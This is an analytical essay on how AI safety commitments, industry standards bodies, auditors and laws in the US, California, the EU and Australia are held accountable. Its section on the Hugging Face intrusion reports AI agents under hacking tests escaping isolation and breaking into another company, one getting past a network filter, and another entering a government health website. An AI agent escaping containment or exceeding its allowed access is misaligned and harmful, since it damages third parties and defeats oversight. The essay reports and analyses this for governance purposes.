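*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) suggests making such promises checkable by having the company, or a firm it hires, turn each commitment into specific controls before a review. For example, a promise to "test thoroughly" might become a rule that staff run the break-in test 200 times in the month before release and keep the logs, which a reviewer can then ask to see. But whoever writes the controls decides how demanding the promise is, so it would be better if the developer did not write them alone.

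Some breaches are clear. Stelling and colleagues report that xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the document in which developers describe a model and its test results, although xAI had promised in its framework to share such results. A draft of the framework had set specific thresholds for dangerous abilities. Grok 4 exceeded those for computer attacks, and the final framework, published in August 2025, had no such thresholds. As with the Council's looser limit, there could be an innocent explanation, but xAI did not have to give one to any outside body.

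Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that their scores measure the wording of companies' documents, not the companies' conduct. A company that ignores its own well-written document will outscore one with strict private practices and a thin document. Without independent audits, outsiders can't tell whether a company's conduct matches its document.

### Anthropic's pause pledge

In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic previously promised to pause development if it did not have adequate safeguards. It rewrote the policy, effective 24 February 2026. Under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

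Anthropic cited competition as its reason, arguing that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the world could become less safe. This is a serious argument, because a pause by one company may protect no one if it only moves that company's customers and researchers to a more reckless rival.

In a close race no developer has a significant lead, so if all of them adopted Anthropic's condition, none would have to pause. Stelling and colleagues had warned a few months earlier that measuring risk against competitors could lead companies to weaken their standards together. Something like this may be happening. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, and that some cited what competitors might do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even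 as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had replaced it with anything durable.

Anthropic announced its change openly, so it withdrew a promise rather than secretly breaking one. But nobody outside the company could make it justify the withdrawal. Under the earlier policy, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer shared their decisions about dangerous models with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is part of Anthropic's own governance. The governments that received the Seoul commitments might have asked whether the new condition was compatible with the promise not to develop a model whose risks it couldn't control, and Anthropic could have replied that it sets its own thresholds. The commitments didn't make anyone responsible for asking that question or judging the reply.

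The informal consequences were mild. The institute's reviewers criticised the change and urged Anthropic to reverse it, but Anthropic's overall grade stayed at C+ and it remained in first place. The unchanged grade may be fair, since the index covers many other things and the reviewers gave Anthropic credit for committing to third-party audits. Still, it suggests that a developer whose rivals look worse can drop its most demanding promise without much damage to its reputation.

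Anthropic's argument is also a good reason to want a joint body, if that body could verify that rivals had stopped too. By the summer, both Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed the option of a verified pause in which companies in several countries would stop together. But the Future of Life Institute points out that their proposals did not specify what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

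### The Hugging Face intrusion

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. On 20 July, OpenAI found that the attackers were probably its own agents, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking skills, and they were supposed to be isolated from the outside world.

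The public therefore first heard of the attack from the victim. OpenAI later disclosed its own part and let two outside organisations, METR and Redwood, investigate. On 26 August OpenAI published its report, and METR and Redwood published theirs. METR found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. The report gave outsiders an account that OpenAI had not written, though METR presumably depended on OpenAI for the records. METR had no power to punish OpenAI for what it found.

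Several others could demand answers. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry in September, according to Axios's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission was also investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers, but Axios reported that this investigation began before OpenAI disclosed the incident, so it isn't evidence that the attack prompted a regulator to act. Hugging Face could perhaps have sued OpenAI, but in early September Nvidia confirmed that it was buying Hugging Face, and Nvidia may not want to sue one of its biggest customers.

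OpenAI itself chose the consequences that came quickly. It paused part of its training for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, as it described in *Path to Astra* (2026). These delays probably cost a lot of money, which gives them some weight as a penalty, but OpenAI decided when they ended. On 20 September another of its agents got past a network filter during training, and OpenAI announced a wider pause, the Press Trust of India reported.

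No joint industry body is known to have investigated the attack, questioned OpenAI or imposed a penalty. The planned standards authority did not exist yet. The Frontier Model Forum may have passed on warnings under its members' information-sharing agreement, but outsiders can't tell.

It isn't clear that OpenAI had broken a joint commitment. Most of the promises about testing concern models that a company is about to release, and OpenAI was running these agents internally. The Future of Life Institute's index, published that same month, had advised OpenAI to assess the risks of using models internally before it used them widely.

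This is roughly the arrangement that optimists about weak forums envision, in which one party reveals a problem, another investigates and a third threatens consequences. The first two steps worked fairly well because the victim was a technically skilled company that noticed the intrusion and disclosed it. If an agent had broken into a small hospital that never noticed, disclosure and investigation would have depended on OpenAI coming forward. By the end of September, no one outside OpenAI was known to have imposed a penalty.

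### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed an accord on controlling advanced AI. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026).

The accord is more specific than the commitments of 2023, and it acquired deadlines when the administration's AI task force met the companies on 3 December. Reuters reported these milestones from a White House statement:

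- By 31 December 2026, the companies will form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of their models. They will also announce a process for introducing controls that stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways.
- By 31 January 2027, they will have minimum internal standards for their controls. Each company "will aim" to have an independent committee of its board meet by then to review its compliance.

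Outsiders will be able to see whether a company has met some of these deadlines, which is an improvement, but they will find it harder to judge the quality of the work. The auditor has to be in place a month before the minimum standards, so at first it may have little to audit against. The standards are also internal, so unless the companies agree on common ones, an auditor could find that two developers had both followed their own rules, even if one set was far more lenient.

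Each company will hire its own auditor, as the factories in Gujarat did before the experiment. The milestones do not provide for anyone to repeat the auditor's work. The board committee offers a second check, and its members may take the job seriously because a scandal would harm their company. But they answer to shareholders, and the milestones do not require them to publish their findings.

The statement mentions no penalty for missing a deadline. Companies may well comply anyway, because ignoring the accord would embarrass the president who announced it, and his administration had used export controls in June to shut off Anthropic's newest models. But their incentive is to please the president, which isn't quite the same as making their models safe, and it will disappear if the White House loses interest.

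Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, that outside testing also needs standards of measurement, a way to tell the right outsiders about a failed check, a duty to fix what the testers find, and clear responsibilities. Testers alone, she said, "can't change companies' behavior". She spoke two weeks before the companies signed the accord, but the December milestones provide little of this. An auditor who found a dangerous fault on 2 January would have no stated duty to tell the task force, and the company would have no stated duty to delay the model.

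Two proposals from the same month would make it easier to check what AI companies do. Amodei wanted outside evaluators to have access similar to an employee's, so they could verify whether a company kept its safety commitments. Rubio-Licht also reports that Elon Musk, who runs xAI, called for leading American and Chinese developers to test one another's models before release. Rivals would have the skill and motive to find faults, but they would also learn a great deal about each other's unreleased products, which may be why developers have been slow to do it.

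### The Paris call

In November 2026, Cohere signed a declaration called the Paris call for AI safety and security. The governments of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed it, along with ten companies, including Mistral. The American and Chinese governments did not sign, though the declaration remains open to them.

According to BetaKit, the companies promised to allow some independent testing, give early warning of problems and shut systems down when something goes badly wrong. They also agreed to disclose what their most advanced models can do and what risks they pose. The promise to shut systems down could be the most valuable, because an agent that breaks into another company can do a lot of damage while its developer decides whether the situation is bad enough to act.

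Nobody has explained who will check these commitments or what the consequences of a breach would be. A company could keep its promise of "some" independent testing by admitting one tester for one afternoon. The call has an advantage over a purely private agreement because governments also signed it. A member of the Canadian parliament could ask a minister what the government had done to find out whether Cohere was keeping its word, and the minister would have to answer, even if only to admit not knowing.

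The call can achieve less without Google and Meta, which have signed only the White House accord. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed both, and Mistral and Cohere have signed only the call. If OpenAI shuts down a dangerous system under the call, it may face the same competitive pressure that Anthropic cited when it gave up its pause pledge, because Google has not promised under the call to do the same.

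Mistral's signature also shows that the earlier record counted for little. In June, Mistral still had not published the framework it committed to in Seoul. The governments could have asked it to do so before it signed again, but they have not said that they did.

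## Laws and official decisions that could bring the bodies under public control

Most AI laws that governments have passed or proposed apply to developers or auditors, and few give anyone power over a body that writes standards. For example, a legislature could require an audit of Arden, the invented developer that failed the Council's break-in test, but still have no way to ask the Council why it raised its limit from 10 successes to 40. Antitrust law is the main exception, because it covers agreements between competitors, including an agreement to found a standards body.

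### Why joint safety rules carry legal risk

The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat a few kinds of agreement, such as price-fixing, as illegal regardless of the justification. They judge most others, including most product standards, under the "rule of reason", weighing an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits to competition.

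A shared test method is fairly easy to defend under antitrust law, since it helps customers compare products. An agreement to hold back models is riskier because it limits what customers can buy. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* treats collaboration on technical standards, release timing and the pace of innovation as legally riskier than warnings about specific vulnerabilities.

Good motives may not protect an industry body from antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court considered an engineering society's ban on price competition among its members. The society argued that cheap engineering would be dangerous. The court rejected this defence because the rule of reason does not let competitors argue that competition itself is unreasonable. AI developers could argue that a testing rule improves their product, since hospitals want models that criminals can't misuse, but this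 argument is weaker for an agreement to slow down development.

In his September essay, Amodei asked the US government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reported that Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), responded a few days later that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulations and an antitrust exemption. He thought the regulations would keep new competitors out while the exemption let existing companies cooperate. Ferguson was giving a personal opinion and didn't name Anthropic. Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026) reported that in August he had called competition among model developers "pretty ferocious", so he presumably thought there was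 competition worth protecting.

Developers probably don't need an antitrust waiver merely to talk about safety. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google didn't need one. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, said that antitrust law doesn't prohibit legitimate cooperation on safety. Stanley Woodward, who was running the division in September, offered to meet any developer with a specific concern. He also alluded to a 2014 statement in which the department and the FTC said that companies could normally share technical information about cyber threats. The Frontier Model Forum's exchange of warnings looks similar to that kind of sharing.

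But some companies seem to want more than that. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reported that AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request a ruse. The request may be sincere, but a broad exemption would equally protect an agreement made for selfish reasons.

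On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow development. The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own, but they object in their complaint that the companies "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability" (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

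The plaintiffs rely heavily on the fact that the other companies' leaders publicly endorsed Amodei's essay on the day he published it. They will have to show that the endorsements amounted to an agreement and that the agreement harmed them. The harm may be difficult to prove. The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) describes how a judge dismissed a similar claim against Google because consumers had no evidence that they would otherwise have had better search engines. AI subscribers would likewise have to show that they missed out on a better model.

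Even a weak antitrust lawsuit can make companies cautious, because plaintiffs who win under American law can collect three times their losses. Guidance from the antitrust agencies would not remove this risk. It describes when the agencies expect to sue, and judges may find it persuasive, but it doesn't bind private plaintiffs.

### Can antitrust law deal with a bad standard?

Courts can hold a standards body itself liable under antitrust law. In the 1970s a volunteer on a committee of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, who worked for the leading maker of a boiler safety device, helped to obtain an official letter suggesting that a competitor's device broke the society's safety code. His company's salesmen used the letter against the competitor. In 1982 the Supreme Court held the society liable, although it had not approved the scheme or profited from it. A court could similarly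 hold the Council liable if an engineer from one member got a rival's model declared unsafe under false pretences. The rival wouldn't have to prove that the Council's board knew.

This antitrust protection mainly helps competitors. Cohere, for example, might have a case if larger developers designed a test to exclude it. But when the Council raises its limit from 10 to 40, more models can go on sale, so a court may see no harm to competition. Antitrust law isn't designed for complaints about safety, such as one from a hospital that suffers a break-in.

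In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler avoided a fine by reporting the cartel. If the Council's members promised one another not to offer anything safer than the limit of 40, they might be fined too. A lenient limit that left each member free to be stricter would be much harder to challenge.

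Antitrust law can also discourage useful sanctions, because competitors who jointly expel another competitor may appear to be boycotting it. In 1985 the Supreme Court held that expulsion from a buyers' cooperative was not automatically illegal, but suggested that it might be if the cooperative had market power or controlled something that competitors needed. The Council could therefore expel Arden at little legal risk while certification hardly matters. Once hospitals refuse to buy uncertified models, expulsion would start to hurt Arden, but it would also carry more legal risk.

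Fair procedures reduce the antitrust risk. If an American standards body notifies the authorities of its work, a 2004 law limits the damages it must pay to the actual loss and guarantees that courts will use the rule of reason. To qualify, the body must have procedures that provide openness, a balance of interests, due process, appeals and consensus. The law doesn't extend this protection to the companies taking part. The 2004 law amended an earlier statute, whose protection Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* describes as only partial.

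This gives the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI an incentive to let outsiders take part and appeal, because a body controlled by just three developers would have trouble showing a balance of interests. A general exemption would remove that incentive, since the founders would get legal protection however they ran the body.

A business review letter might be a better option. The companies would describe their plan to the Justice Department, which would state whether it intended to sue. The department normally publishes both the request and its reply, so outsiders would learn something about the authority's rules. The department can still sue if the facts change.

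Antitrust experts surveyed for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) mostly favoured guidance of this kind and opposed an exemption. One warned of industries that had set anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications". The experts were still asking for guidance in mid-November. The Chamber is a business lobby and quoted them anonymously, so the survey shows little about general opinion, but their arguments can be judged on their merits. The two agencies are also rewriting their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors, last issued in 2000, according to the Chamber's *The Prompt* (2026).

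### California's approved verifiers

California chose to supervise the auditors instead of the standards bodies. It enacted two laws in September 2026. The first, *SB 813* (CalMatters, 2026), requires the state's Government Operations Agency to decide by 1 January 2028 how to designate "independent verification organisations", AI auditors with proven expertise in assessing risk.

An applicant has to tell the agency which tests and methods it plans to use. The agency must have a procedure for suspending or ending a designation and consider grounds such as false statements, conflicts of interest and poor cybersecurity. Each organisation will report every year to the agency and the legislature on its methods and on any changes in funding that affect its independence. If an organisation blacks out part of a document, it has to explain why and keep the full version for five years.

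SB 813 provides supervisory accountability in Grant and Keohane's sense, but the annual report doesn't have to include how many models failed. The bill also does not require any developer to hire a verification organisation. If only careful developers hire one, the careless ones will not be tested or questioned.

The law might not cover the planned authority. A verification organisation has to be an auditor working on behalf of somebody else, so a body that only wrote standards and certified auditors would not count. If the authority tested models itself, it could apply to become one. But the agency must consider whether an organisation is free from the control of the company it assesses, and a body run by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic could hardly claim to be free from their control when assessing their models.

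Earlier versions of SB 813 would have given private certifiers more power. One version made a certificate a defence against lawsuits over injuries. A later version made it a rebuttable presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, so an injured person would have had to rebut that presumption to win. Under the final law, an audit is relevant to such a lawsuit but doesn't decide it, so courts can still consider whether the audit's standard was too lenient.

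The legislature also dropped a plan for more public control, in which a seven-member state commission would have written standards for AI audits (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 813*, 2026). Two members would have come from AI businesses, and the others would have included the attorney general and representatives of academia, workers and civil society. The final law instead directs the agency to consider existing standards, including those of AI companies, and to convene working groups that include engineers from competing AI developers. California will control who may call itself a verification organisation, but others may still write most of the tests.

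### What AB 1405 asks of auditors

The second law, set out in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), will require anyone who sells or conducts certain AI audits in California to register with the same agency from 1 January 2029. It applies to audits of the internal controls that a developer needs to comply with state law. For example, California already requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, so an audit of whether Arden follows its framework would probably count.

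Auditors may not review their own work or have a financial interest that would impair their judgement. They can't assign an audit to anyone who, in the previous 12 months, was responsible for its subject at the developer. Anyone can report misconduct, and the agency can investigate, remove an auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general. Before removal, the auditor gets a chance to correct the problem or contest the decision. Licensed accountants can meet many of the requirements by following their profession's standards, and their state board would investigate them.

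These rules should catch some obvious conflicts of interest, but the experiment in Gujarat suggests that they are not enough while developers choose and pay their auditors. AB 1405 expressly allows reasonable payment from the developer. Under SB 813, payment to a verification organisation may not depend on the result, but the organisation could still lose a customer by writing a strict report. Neither requires anyone to repeat part of the auditor's work.

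An earlier version of AB 1405 would have stopped auditors from taking a job with a developer for 12 months after auditing it. The final version prohibits them from seeking or accepting one only while they are taking part in the audit, so an auditor could apply to the developer days after finishing. The auditor has to describe the audit's limitations and any deficiencies, but the report goes to the developer, which does not have to publish it.

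The agency expected to spend between $5 million and $10 million a year on the register under a 2025 version of the bill, according to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025). Registration fees may cover this, but the law caps them at the reasonable cost of running the scheme.

One clause could give an industry body public authority. It requires auditors to follow "widely recognized industry standards" where suitable ones exist. If most developers adopted the Council's test, auditors might have to use it, and the state could punish an auditor who ignored it. But the law gives nobody the right to ask the Council for its reasons. This is close to the semi-privatised authority that concerned Stone. If the agency notices the problem in time, it may be able to prevent it by writing regulations and adding professional standards for auditors.

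### What California might take back

Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations on 18 November 2026 that go much further than the two laws. According to Random Lengths News, whose article reads like the governor's own announcement, the recommendations call for the state rather than the companies to set baseline standards for all AI developers. They would require independent testing during training, development and deployment. They would also let the state order the immediate shutdown of a dangerous model in an emergency and cap the use of AI to build more capable AI.

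Under this plan, the Council could still suggest a limit of 40, but the state would decide whether to accept it. Californians who thought the limit too lenient could question an official or vote against the governor. This would greatly increase political control over the standard, even if the Council still had no duty to answer to the public.

Civil servants would not necessarily conduct every test under the plan. Gillian Hadfield, one of the experts who advised on the recommendations, has long argued for licensed private regulators that compete under government supervision.

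None of this is law yet. The legislature would have to pass new bills, and Newsom leaves office in January 2027.

### The federal testing centre

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Department of Commerce, is the American government's main office for testing advanced AI models. The department formed it in June 2025 by reorganising the AI Safety Institute. The centre tests models under voluntary agreements with developers and helps to develop voluntary standards. It is not a regulator and cannot itself fine a developer or keep a model off the market.

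The centre could still repeat some of an auditor's tests, as the independent engineers did in Gujarat, but developers can refuse to cooperate if the scheme is voluntary. In Britain, Anthropic decided not to submit Claude Mythos 5.1 to the government's AI institute for testing before release, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). An institute that depends on developers' cooperation may also hesitate to publish results that embarrass them. A parliamentary committee has called for the British institute to have a basis in statute, which could help if the statute also gave it a right of access.

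### Private standards in European law

The European Union also relies on private standards bodies, but keeps more control over the result. Its AI Act states many requirements in general terms, such as that a high-risk AI system must be appropriately accurate and secure. The European Commission has asked CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations whose members are national standards bodies, to work out the details.

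Once CEN and CENELEC have adopted a standard, the Commission can publish a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities then assume that a company following the standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers, which is called a "presumption of conformity". Companies can choose another method, but must show that it works. Most will probably find the standard easier, so the people who write it will have a large influence on what the law means in practice.

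EU law gives public authorities power over AI standards themselves, as well as over the companies that follow them. The European Commission writes the request for a standard, assesses the result and can decline to publish a reference to it. If a national government or the European Parliament objects, the Commission can restrict or withdraw the reference. If the standards bodies deliver nothing suitable, the AI Act allows the Commission to write its own "common specifications".

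Courts also have some control. In 2016 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that it could interpret harmonised standards, which are written at the Commission's request, because they form part of EU law. In 2024 it ruled that the public interest required free access to several of them, including standards on toy safety. If the Council's limit had the same status, a university group could obtain the text and a judge could decide what it meant. But neither ruling lets a judge replace a lenient limit with a stricter one.

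The committee that writes the AI standards has attracted criticism. In January 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, found that 55 per cent of the committee's 143 members worked for companies or consultancies and 9 per cent came from civil society.

The membership count is good evidence that business has more people taking part, but weaker evidence that business gets what it wants. Members belong to national delegations, and national standards bodies vote on the final text. A consultant or a manufacturer who buys AI may also disagree with a company that sells it. But Büthe and Mattli found that early and well-organised participants have the most influence, and large companies can afford to attend every meeting. Counting members can't show which objections changed the text, so comparing successive drafts would be more informative.

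### The Commission's code of practice

The Commission organised the drafting more directly for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT. Its AI Office appointed independent experts to lead work on a code of practice. Developers, academics and campaigners commented on several drafts, and the experts published the final text in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

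Developers can use the code to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signing is voluntary, but the Act's duties are binding, and the Commission can fine a developer that breaches them up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Meta refused to sign but must still comply with the Act. By contrast, a developer that leaves the Frontier Model Forum is presumably no longer bound by its obligations there.

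It is also clearer who is accountable for the code than for standards set by a developer-only body. The Commission organised the drafting and accepted the code as adequate, so a member of the European Parliament who thinks it too weak can question the Commission, whose officials have to defend it. Companies could still have influenced the experts, and public participation doesn't guarantee a strict text.

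The AI Act lets developers use the code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is available. If CEN and CENELEC later write standards for general-purpose models, developers who follow them would get the stronger presumption of conformity, and the drafting would move from experts chosen by a public office to a private committee.

### Australia's plan for a regulator

Australia announced in November 2026 that it would create a regulator for the most advanced AI, after an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government health website and the government considered OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. According to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), companies would have to manage security and serious risks, publish safety frameworks, report incidents quickly, allow independent evaluation and follow updated standards, or face "significant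 penalties".

All these duties would fall on AI companies. The regulator might be able to demand Arden's test data without asking the Council, so the Council's silence would matter less. But if the law accepted a Council certificate as an independent evaluation, the Council's limit would matter in Australia too.

The announcement came without a draft bill, and the government had not defined a "frontier AI company" or decided how large the penalties would be. It also has to decide whether it may use companies' voluntary reports against them. A parliamentary committee recommended limiting such use to encourage early reporting. These limits would resemble the American scheme for reporting pilots' mistakes and have the same drawback for accountability.

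### When several countries are involved

A standards body can write one rule for the whole world, but each government can enforce only its own law, so an American antitrust waiver would not protect developers in Europe. Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) explains, in a discussion of pricing software, that EU competition law can apply to coordinated behaviour or exchanges of information even without a formal agreement. The EU could therefore investigate developers over a joint rule that the United States had permitted.

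Governments have some power over foreign companies that want to sell to their citizens, but a small country that makes expensive demands risks losing access to a model. It has even less power over a foreign standards body that sells nothing there. An Australian regulator could fine Arden for breaking Australian law, but it probably couldn't make a Californian Council hand over its minutes.

A government could solve part of this problem by attaching conditions when it recognises a standard. It could accept the Council's certificates only if the Council agreed to provide test data, explain changes and answer questions from the regulator. If several countries set the same conditions, the Council would lose a much larger market by refusing them.

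### Whether recognition brings control

Public recognition gives a private standard more authority, so recognition increases accountability only if the government also gets some power over the standard or the body that wrote it. If the Council raised its limit from 10 to 40, the consequences would differ greatly from one measure to another.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Whom it reaches | Likely effect on the new limit |
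|---|---|---|---|
| US antitrust law | In force; agencies have considered guidance on AI safety | The body and its members | Little, unless members agreed not to compete on safety |
| California's SB 813 | Enacted; rules due by 2028 | Auditors that seek designation | The state could question auditors that used it |
| California's AB 1405 | Enacted; registration required from 2029 | Auditors | Auditors might have to follow it |
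| California's recommendations | Not enacted | Developers | The state could set a stricter limit |
| EU harmonised standards | Legal framework in force | Standards and the companies using them | No presumption until the Commission accepts it |
| EU code of practice | In use | Developers of general-purpose models | The Commission could find it inadequate |
| Australia's plan | Announced without a draft bill | Developers | Depends on the bill |

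In the EU, the Commission publishes a reference to a specific version of a standard. If the Council loosened that standard, the old version would keep its legal status until the Council persuaded the Commission to accept the new one. AB 1405, by contrast, refers to widely recognised standards in general, so Californian auditors could start using the limit of 40 once enough of the industry had adopted it, without any official decision.

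The drawback of recognising specific versions is that AI tests become outdated quickly. If the Council revised its test four times a year and officials needed six months to review each version, the legal version would always be out of date. A government could reduce the delay by accepting stricter versions automatically and reviewing only those that loosen a limit or remove a task. It would still need staff who could tell when a change the Council called an improvement had loosened the test.
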